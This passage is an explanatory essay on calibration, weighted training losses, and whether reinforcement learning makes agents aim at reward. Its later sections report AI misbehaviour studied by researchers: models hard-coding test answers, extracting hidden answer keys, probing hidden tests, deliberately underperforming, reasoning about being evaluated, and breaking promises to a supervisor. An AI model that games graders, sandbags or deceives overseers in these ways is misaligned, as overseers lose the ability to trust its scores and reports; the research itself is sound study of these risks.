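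Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only smooth corrections, which change nearby scores by similar amounts. Let g be the largest reduction in squared loss that a smooth correction can achieve, and let e be the smooth calibration error. This error measures how strongly the program's mistakes, y − f(x), are associated with its own scores: it is the highest average of (y − f(x))η(f(x)) over all smooth functions η with values between −1 and 1. Then

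$$e^2\;\le\;g\;\le\;2e.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from moving every score by eη, where η is the function that gives the calibration error e. The association between η and the mistakes lowers the expected squared loss by 2e², and the size of the move adds back at most e², so the loss falls by at least e². For example, if a program gives every case a probability of 0.7 and the event happens 60% of the time, the calibration error is 0.1. Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.24, a drop of 0.01, which equals e². If no smooth correction could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error would be at most 0.01.

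Being optimal within a restricted class doesn't guarantee any of this. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability is one half. The fitted curve climbs through that range, so most of its probabilities there are wrong, even though no other curve in the class has a lower loss. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce that shape. A program that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this data but has a higher loss than the fitted curve.

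A deep network can usually express such corrections with an extra layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that such easy gains shouldn't remain once a network is well trained. They make this precise for a procedure that minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity. If correcting the outputs adds at most 1 to the complexity, the available gain g can't exceed λ, because otherwise the corrected network would have a lower total. Whether ordinary training amounts to such a procedure depends on the unsettled question of implicit regularisation.

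This fits the X-ray results. The pseudo-cost in the third test depends only on the information a network has extracted, so rescaling the network's scores doesn't change it. An algorithm with this kind of cost would pass the first test but could fail the second, as the X-ray network did.

The argument requires that corrections can't lower the loss on new cases, but a network that has memorised its training data may meet this condition only on that data. According to Błasiok and colleagues, this explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Developers trained them to fit small data sets perfectly, which worsened their loss on new images. Large language models are trained on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

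### Language models and the meaning of their answers

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, learning to predict text under a proper loss. Base models tend to be well calibrated about the next token. This is enough for multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, but most answers can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

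In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether base models are also calibrated about meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated about meanings if its most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where this share is 70%.

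Nothing in the training loss mentions meanings, but the argument about easy gains still applies. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on questions where its favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, brings the confidence down to 60%. The average loss per question falls by

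$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated about meanings exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers its loss. They assume that training has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They prove only weaker versions of this assumption, but it is much more modest than assuming that the model is optimal among all functions.

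A language model writes one token at a time, so to lower the total probability of answers that mean "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before any wording is fixed. This is easy only if the model's internal state already carries a good estimate of how likely it is to end up with each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that base models will be calibrated if they can forecast their own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are correct.

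More than 650 evaluations covered open models from several families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two data sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated than small ones, including some with under a billion parameters. One would expect this if calibration depends on local optimality, since a weak model can also be locally optimal and give its answers the right probabilities even when many of them are wrong.

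### What tuning and written reasoning change

Many of the models tuned to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To separate the effects of the tuning stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned only to imitate example answers were better calibrated. A version also tuned with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of ranked answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Imitating examples uses the same proper loss as the original training, but preference optimisation does not.

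More recent work is consistent with the general pattern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It also notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests a repair method on four badly calibrated models that developers had tuned on preferences or human feedback. These models were chosen because they were badly calibrated, so they don't show how common the problem is.

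Minimising the new loss may itself produce this overconfidence, so the overconfidence doesn't prove that the tuned models are bad at minimising it. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the rest. A calibrated base model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Developers then tune it with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, with strength 0.1. The expected rewards for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, so by the formula for the optimal tuned model, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The perfectly optimised model therefore answers A 92% of the time, although A is right only 60% of the time, while a poorly optimised model might have stayed closer to calibration.

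If the loss is responsible, changing it should help. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) starts from the finding that rewards based on whether an answer is right worsen calibration and increase false statements. The paper instead trains models to make the spread of meanings in their answers match how often they are right, and reports that calibration improved.

Written reasoning also worsens calibration, even in base models. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning helps a model reach answers it could not have produced immediately, which also means it can't predict those answers before it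 starts.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on for each of five base models, in each of three answering styles, to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted poorly, which supports the explanation. The test also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But there were only 15 cases, and the six with poor predictions were the five with written reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. The result may therefore reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

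The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect base models to behave differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model learns to match what people write, so if most written answers to a question repeat the same myth, giving that myth a high probability lowers the training loss.

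## Why training on the true objective can do worse

Developers who consider a missed pneumonia far worse than a false alarm usually write that judgement into the training loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx had found that doing so made their X-ray networks perform slightly worse, and they then studied the practice directly with the economist David Autor in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025). They call the assumption behind it the "aligned learning premise", which holds that training a model on the user's own error weights gives the best performance by those weights, because the weights can then influence what the model learns. The alternative is to train on an unweighted loss and apply the weights to the finished model's probabilities. The alternative did better in both of their applications, even when they scored it by the weighted loss.

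### Two experiments

The first experiment used 91,324 chest X-rays from the same collection as before, each with a single label, either one of 14 diseases or "no finding". The network had to give a probability for every label, where the earlier study asked only about pneumonia. Some networks trained on a loss in which each pneumonia image counted 99 times as much as any other. The rest trained without weights, and the researchers then converted each probability $q_y$ for label $y$ into the best score under the weights $w$:

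$$p_y=\frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}.$$

If an unweighted network gives an image a 2% chance of pneumonia, the adjusted score is 1.98/(1.98 + 0.98), or about 67%. The researchers repeated the comparison with the extra weight on three other conditions, and ran it once with every label weighted inversely to its frequency.

The second experiment used CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs that comes in versions with 10 and 100 classes. The model was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, already trained on a large set of other images. The extra weight went to the hardest class, which was cats in the 10-class version and maple trees in the 100-class version.

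Each figure below is an average over five training runs. Utility scores the final choice of a single label, which gets the weight of its class if correct and zero if wrong.

| Extra weight on | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
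| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare labels (inverse frequency) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, the adjusted networks had the lower weighted loss in every run and after every epoch (a full pass through the training images). In every setting except infiltration, the worst adjusted run had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. The researchers used the test images to pick the best point in each run, which makes both methods look better than they are, but that choice can't have decided the outcome for pneumonia. The 27% for cats looks large mainly because the loss was already close to zero.

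### Internal and external alignment

Autor and colleagues distinguish two ways a training loss can fail its users. Internal alignment fails if training on the loss doesn't produce the model that performs best on that loss. External alignment fails if the model, even with the best rule for turning its scores into decisions, doesn't give the user the highest expected utility.

Internal alignment failed in all seven settings, because an unweighted network with adjusted scores always had the lower weighted loss. External alignment failed less clearly. Adjusting the scores after training raised utility by about 6% for pneumonia and by less than 1% for both kinds of photograph, but did not change it for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Utility changes only when a different label ranks highest, so many improvements in the scores do not affect it.

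Internal alignment here means that a model is optimal for its training loss. It is easy to confuse with the "inner alignment" of Hubinger and colleagues, which concerns an objective that the system itself optimises for. Autor and colleagues draw an analogy between the two but don't claim that their classifiers contain such an objective.

If a hospital's program misses too many cases, the hospital could retrain it with a higher weight on misses, or keep the program and apply that weight to its probabilities. On this evidence, retraining could make the program worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, while applying the weight to the existing probabilities would not.

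### Choosing a score and learning to tell cases apart

Autor and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two effects of a loss function. It determines which score is best given what the network has extracted from an image, and how far the loss falls when the network learns to tell cases apart more finely. They call these the incentive to choose and the incentive to learn, though neither requires the network to want anything. Weighting the loss gets the choice of score right, but it can weaken the incentive to learn.

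The effect shows up in the lowest expected loss that any score can achieve for a patient with a given risk. In the notation used for CheXNeXt, with risk γ, weight β on pneumonia and best score $a_\beta(\gamma)$, it is

$$H_\beta(\gamma)=-\beta\gamma\log a_\beta(\gamma)-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\log\big(1-a_\beta(\gamma)\big).$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the unweighted loss has β = 0.5 and the 99-to-1 loss has β = 0.99. Under the 99-to-1 loss, the best score for a patient with a 1% risk is 0.5, which gives a loss of (0.0099 + 0.0099) × 0.693 = 0.0137.

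| Risk of pneumonia | Lowest loss, unweighted | Lowest loss, weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0280 | 0.0137 |
| 1.9% | 0.0471 | 0.0184 |
| 10% | 0.1625 | 0.0310 |
| 30% | 0.3054 | 0.0333 |
| 50% | 0.3466 | 0.0280 |
| 70% | 0.3054 | 0.0193 |

Suppose some feature of the images splits patients with a 50% risk into two equal groups, with risks of 30% and 70%. Learning this feature lowers the unweighted loss for these patients by 0.041. It lowers the weighted loss by only 0.0017, because the feature hardly changes the best weighted score, which is between 0.97 and 1 for all of them.

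A second feature splits patients with a 1% risk into equal groups at 0.1% and 1.9%. Learning it lowers the unweighted loss by 0.0025 and the weighted loss by 0.0029. So on this scale, the weights strengthen the incentive to learn small distinctions among patients below 1% risk and weaken it among patients above 1%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal incentive is higher at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might therefore be better in some settings.

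Whether any of this does harm depends on the penalty for learning. Suppose the two groups of patients are equally common and learning each feature carries a penalty equivalent to 0.002. Unweighted training then learns both features, but weighted training learns only the second. The weighted network has a higher weighted loss than the unweighted one, so internal alignment fails. External alignment still holds, because a doctor who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should flag everyone above 1% risk, including patients at both 30% and 70%.

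Now suppose the network has room for only one feature. Unweighted training picks the first, which is no use to this doctor, and weighted training picks the second. Without the second feature, the doctor's expected cost for a patient at 1% risk is 0.99, whether she flags or clears everybody. With it, she can clear the patients at 0.1% and flag those at 1.9%, which lowers her expected cost to 0.54, so the aligned learning premise is true in this case.

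### The scale of the weights

These figures depend on the weights adding up to 1. If a developer writes them as 99 and 1 instead, every entry in the weighted column becomes 100 times as large, and both features are worth far more with weights than without. Autor and colleagues reply that a developer would offset this in practice by making the training steps smaller.

In their experiments, they scaled the weights differently, so that a model that predicts the base rates for every image has the same loss with and without weights. In a task with two classes and 1% positive cases, that would mean weights of about 1.21 for positive cases and 0.012 for negative ones. A network could then cut its weighted loss from 0.056 to 0.017 just by answering 50% every time, which would leave only 0.017 to reduce by looking at the images. Without weights, the network can lower its loss of 0.056 only by looking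 at the images.

The X-ray networks were also trained with Adam, which adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, so the overall scale of the loss probably mattered little. At any scale, the weights change which distinctions lower the loss most. That part of the explanation seems stronger than the claim that weights reduce the benefit of learning in general.

As in the earlier study, the network's estimates may also be noisier because a few images carry much of the weight. About 0.3% of the X-rays show pneumonia, so with a weight of 99, roughly 200 training images carry nearly a quarter of the total weight. In the smaller CIFAR set, cats make up a tenth of the photographs and carry over 90% of the total weight.

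Autor and colleagues reject a version of this explanation because it would predict that unweighted networks outperform weighted ones even without adjustment, when in fact unadjusted networks do significantly worse. That prediction may not follow, because unadjusted scores are on the wrong scale for the weighted loss, however precise the underlying probabilities are. Noise would also help explain why the gap for pneumonia is 7% here but was about 0.4% in the earlier study, which averaged 96 networks per image. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of classes. Averaging many networks on the many-class task would help separate the two explanations.

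### A general case for adding preferences later

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when the advice to add preferences afterwards holds for every user, whatever their costs. Gans treats training as a choice of Q, the spread of probabilities that a model assigns to different cases. The average of Q has to equal the base rate, and training minimises

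$$\mathbb{E}[H(Q)]+C(Q).$$

H is the lowest achievable loss at each probability, as in the table above. C is a learning friction that represents limited data, limited capacity, complexity penalties and anything else that makes an informative model harder to obtain. It has the same role as the pseudo-cost in the earlier study.

The main result needs two further assumptions. Putting preferences into the loss must reduce the value of information, and reduce it more for more informative models. It must also be possible to rank the models that the two kinds of training produce, so that one is at least as informative as the other. Gans then proves that weighted training pulls the model's probabilities toward the base rate. Nobody who makes the best use of the probabilities can gain from that, because a person with more informative probabilities can always do at least as well. (An extra assumption,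 that more informative models cost at least as much to learn, yields the further result that weighted training spends less on learning.)

The assumption about the value of information is less innocent than it looks. With weights $w_1$ on positive cases and $w_0$ on negative ones, the value of a small distinction at probability q, relative to a loss with both weights equal to 1, is

$$\rho(q)=\frac{w_0w_1}{(1-q)w_0+q\,w_1}.$$

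This ratio runs from $w_1$ at q = 0 to $w_0$ at q = 1, so it stays at or below 1 only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 meet this condition, but with weights of 99 and 1 the ratio is never below 1, so every distinction becomes at least as valuable as before. The CIFAR experiments used weights that average 1, so the weight on cats or maple trees had to be above 1. Gans therefore warns that the condition needs checking, and the theorem doesn't straightforwardly explain those results.

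The ranking assumption can also fail. If, in the example above, the model trained without weights learns only the first feature and the model trained with weights learns only the second, neither is more informative than the other, and which is better depends on the user's loss function.

Gans offers a test of this explanation, which is to calibrate both models, choose a cutoff, and average the amount by which each model's probabilities exceed it, counting zero for those below. If weighted training has made the probabilities less spread out, the weighted model's average should be no higher than the other model's at any cutoff. If the model with the higher average changes with the cutoff, something else is affecting the probabilities.

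### When weights belong in training

Weighted training does better than unweighted training when nobody adjusts the scores afterward, as happened in the pneumonia experiment. Provost (2000), in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Datasets 101*, warned that using a standard classifier without moving its threshold "may well be a critical mistake", and noted that a simple calculation gives the right threshold when the costs and class frequencies are known.

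Research on cost-sensitive learning, which studies tasks where some errors are worse than others, mostly favours using the costs to make decisions rather than to train the model. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, compared the approaches on nine real data sets, with costs that could differ from case to case, as the amount at stake does in fraud detection. Using the costs to make decisions was generally more effective than using them in training or at both stages. These findings suggest that weights in training are often unnecessary. Autor and colleagues believe they were the first to show that the weights can make a model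 worse even when it is judged by the weighted loss it was trained on.

For harder decisions, training on the true objective can do better. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider problems such as finding the shortest route when travel times are uncertain. Suppose two routes really take 20 and 25 minutes. Predictions of 10 and 15 minutes are badly wrong but lead to the right choice, while predictions of 23 and 22 are much closer but lead to the wrong one. A simple model that can't predict every travel time well should therefore be most accurate where errors would change the choice. According to the review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), training on the loss from the resulting decisions beat the usual approach on shortest-path, assignment and portfolio problems. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning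 through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, point out a drawback, which is that this method often requires solving the whole decision problem repeatedly during training.

People may also be bad at using probabilities. Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, although the researchers had told them that the AI's scores were well calibrated. If each unit of information takes attention to process, a less informative model can be better for the user when the benefit of saving attention outweighs the harm from worse decisions. This argument holds only if nobody can simplify the more informative model's output. If a hospital can show its doctors "flag" or "clear" instead of probabilities, it can keep the unweighted network.

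Gans extends the comparison to chatbots. Tuning a language model on a reward builds one set of preferences into it. The alternative is to draw several answers from the untuned model and have a separate scorer pick one. If the reward is correct and stays fixed, optimal tuning never lowers expected quality. If priorities vary between users, a model tuned hard toward one set of priorities does worse than a selector that finds the best possible answer for each user. But that selector is idealised, since a real one can choose only from the answers drawn. If the untuned model produces the best answer once in a million attempts, a draw of 100 answers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Under the usual penalty with a strength of 0.05, and a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, the optimal tuned model would give it more than 99% of the time. But real training would first have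 to sample that answer, and the chance of doing so is also one in a million on each attempt.

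## Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

Training on a reward can only strengthen answers that the model produces. How it strengthens them is relevant to the widespread belief that an agent trained on a reward ends up aiming at that reward. This belief is a version of the claim that an agent internally pursues its training loss.

### What reward does in training

Suppose an agent can choose action A, which brings a reward of 1, or action B, which brings 3. It has one adjustable parameter, θ, and it chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With θ at 0, it chooses each action half the time. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent acts and the training code then changes θ:

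$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\log\pi(a).$$

Here a is the action the agent took, π(a) is the probability it gave that action, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size, which we set to 1. The derivative is 1 − p if the agent took A and −p if it took B.

If the agent takes A, θ rises by 1 × 0.5 and the probability of A goes from 50% to 62%. If A's reward had been 3, θ would have risen by 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The update makes the worse action more likely because the agent took it and the reward was positive. Training favours B only on average. Taking A raises θ by 0.5 and taking B lowers it by 1.5, so the expected change is −0.5. For training to favour B, the agent also has to try it.

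The reward is used in this calculation only as a multiplier in the training code. The agent does not have to receive it as an input, and θ can reach a value that favours B without encoding anything about reward.

When an agent takes many actions in a row, basic policy-gradient training strengthens each one in proportion to its return, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

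$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of each attempt. Without discounting, every step of a successful attempt then has the same return, including steps that contributed nothing.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO, a method in which a language model writes several answers to the same question. The multiplier for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and one of five answers is right. The average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the multiplier is 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. If all five are right, there is no update. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, leaves the multipliers unchanged.

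The reward in that study depended only on the final answer, yet training also moved the model toward its "thinking" mode. The paper suggests this may have happened because the multipliers favoured answers resembling that mode. If so, training reinforced a behaviour that nobody had chosen to reward, because it tended to accompany right answers.

### The argument that reward is not the aim

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner (2022) for the point that a model can consistently get high reward without representing reward at all. The argument starts from the update described above, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent that reaches a door in a maze has probably been processing walls and doors, so training makes it better at getting to doors. Training could strengthen the aim of getting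 reward only if the agent first acted on some representation of reward.

Training selects agents for high reward, but it does not have to produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. In the mazes where every door is red, training selects equally for reaching doors and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but hardly anybody makes that their main aim.

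Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds an optimal strategy, but their conditions typically include trying every action often enough. One such action is tampering with the computer that stores the reward, and an agent that never tries this gets no update in favour of it. An agent that understood the consequences might avoid tampering because the resulting updates would change what it cares about.

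A better reply compares agents across many tasks. An agent that learns a separate proxy for each task needs a new one whenever the task changes, whereas an agent can use the same approach everywhere if it works out what will score well with the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues argue that more training therefore naturally leads agents to aim for high scores from the grader, and that this aim would be hard to train away. When a proxy such as "go to red things" stops matching the reward, the agent's score falls and training corrects the agent. But an agent that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly keeps scoring well, so training doesn't correct it.

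The premise that an agent would have to stumble on the idea of reward is also weaker for language models. They are trained on text about graders, unit tests and cheating before the reward stage begins, so their earliest attempts can already include reasoning about what a test is likely to check. If this leads to a passing solution, the update strengthens that reasoning. I think this is the most important difference between language models and the maze agents that the original argument fits best.

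The replies show that training can make a model aim at reward, but not that it must. Both sides accept the same update rule but disagree about which computations a model runs while it earns rewards.

Writers sometimes use "reward" to mean different things, such as the number in the training code, the grader's approval, or success at the task as the developers intended it. A coding model that writes the expected answers directly into its program to pass the unit tests gets the grader's approval without doing the task, and it may do so without caring about the number.

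### Several motives for the same behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues would call "reach a door" the base objective of the maze agent's training and "reach something red" a possible mesa-objective, meaning an objective that the trained agent itself optimises for.

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, extends this idea to motives in general. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates it, a "cognitive pattern" is more likely to influence a deployed system if its actions during training cause training to keep it. Three kinds of pattern do this well:

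- Fitness-seekers aim at being kept, or at something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal, and try to be kept because influence in deployment would help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims and habits that happen to score well in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 100 tasks. It can solve 90 of them properly, but it can pass the tests for the other ten only by editing the test files. A model that does only what the developer intended passes 90. A model that also edits the test files passes all 100, whether it aims at the grader's approval, schemes to reach deployment, or has no aim beyond the task but habitually edits test files when tests keep failing. Training therefore favours some kind of cheating over honest work, but the scores don't favour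 any of these three cheating models over the others.

An observer who sees only these results should, by Bayes' rule, leave the prior odds between any two of the cheating models unchanged. All three may have zero regret on the training reward, but only the one that aims at approval pursues something close to that reward for its own sake.

The prior odds have to come from other considerations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that fitness-seekers and schemers both have the advantage of a single goal that applies everywhere. A schemer also needs to keep checking that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If that check never changes its behaviour in training, the computation behind it may degrade. These are reasonable guesses about what neural networks learn easily, but nobody has measured these effects well enough to put numbers on the odds.

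*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on an AI's motives. The model also assumes that one way of behaving in training is best, but real systems often fall short of it, and their particular mistakes may show which motive they have.

A rival account, which Anthropic calls the persona selection model, starts from the text that a language model learned to predict. Under this account, a chatbot simulates a character, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine its behaviour. On this view, an observer would predict what a chatbot does by considering what such a character would do, as well as what earned reward.

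### When the reward and the task come apart

In the best-known early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skill at the game but uses it for something other than what its developers rewarded.

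The agent clearly hadn't learned to aim at the coin, but the experiment may not rule out an aim at reward. An agent would also have run right if it wanted reward and believed that reaching the right-hand end produced it. As with the two doctors, behaviour alone can't distinguish an unexpected aim from a mistaken belief. But there was no sign that this small network had beliefs about reward, so a learned tendency to run right is the simpler explanation.

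Researchers can change a language model's beliefs about its grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model then generalised to act on those preferences. This shows that a language model can act on information about its grader. It doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour, because the researchers set out to produce it.

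Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. It found that rewarding a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, can lead to misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. This may be because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task, or because it learns something about what kind of character it is, as the persona account would suggest.

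In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that a reward hack is acceptable. This narrows the gap between what they ask for and what they reward, and it partly prevents misaligned behaviour from spreading. If the same hack with the same reward generalises differently when the instructions change, the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns to aim at.

### One model, three scores

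METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow.

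| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that never cheated would have had the same estimate under all three rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. An observer would have predicted these attempts correctly by expecting the model to get the score by any available means, rather than to do the tasks within the rules.

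The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a ratio that exaggerates how much of the record consists of cheating. The suite has few very long tasks, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot, and METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Counting cheating as success also raises the score of any model that cheats successfully. The way the model cheated is stronger evidence for "get the score" than the ratio is, since ordinary incompetence wouldn't lead it to extract an answer key.

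Even so, the attempts don't reveal why it cheated. It may have aimed at METR's score, or it may have learned a collection of tricks from coding tasks in which similar tricks had worked. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### Reasoning about graders

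Researchers can also look for evidence in the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the model o3 saved during training for capabilities, before any safety training. They found that "metagaming", their term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the story of a task, increased over this part of training in tests of both alignment and capability.

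A narrower kind of reasoning, about whether the task was an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts at such tests, although the model hadn't trained on them. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a task about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The model's reasoning also depended on the consequences of its score. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training. This increase did not occur when they told it that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

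Later training had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The improvement on the first test may mean that the model learned to act well for the intended reasons, or that it learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI couldn't yet tell which. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also found lower scores for the released o3 than for the earlier versions, which fits either explanation.

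A model can think about a grader without aiming to please it, just as a student may wonder what an examiner wants and still write what she believes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour, and they couldn't tell from the model's written reasoning why it took misaligned actions. On a subset of the tests used in Anthropic's study, they also found none of the broader misalignment that study had reported. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare in this part of o3's training, so there was little of it to generalise from.

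A model can also take the grader into account without mentioning it in its written reasoning. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and, in about 5% of sampled episodes, found signs of grader awareness that appeared in neither the prompt nor the written reasoning.

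In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This comes closer than any record of behaviour could to showing that the model internally pursues reward, because it suggests that the model uses the representation to get reward. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing unrelated representations turned out not to lower the reward.

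### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that aims at the grader's approval should change its behaviour when it comes to believe that the grader wants something else, while an agent acting from fixed habit should not. To test for this difference, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that gave each copy an opposite account of the grader's preferences, then compared what the copies did.

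Each set of documents also gave a second party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference to the grader's, so that a model couldn't follow both. In an earlier version without this contrast, models had inferred one party's preferences from another's. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

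The researchers used documents because models often recognise a test when the prompt directly states what the grader wants. For instance, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test of loyalty and wrote the code the user preferred.

In one experiment, two copies of a version of o3 had to promise a supervisor that they wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete their coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

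| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 68 |

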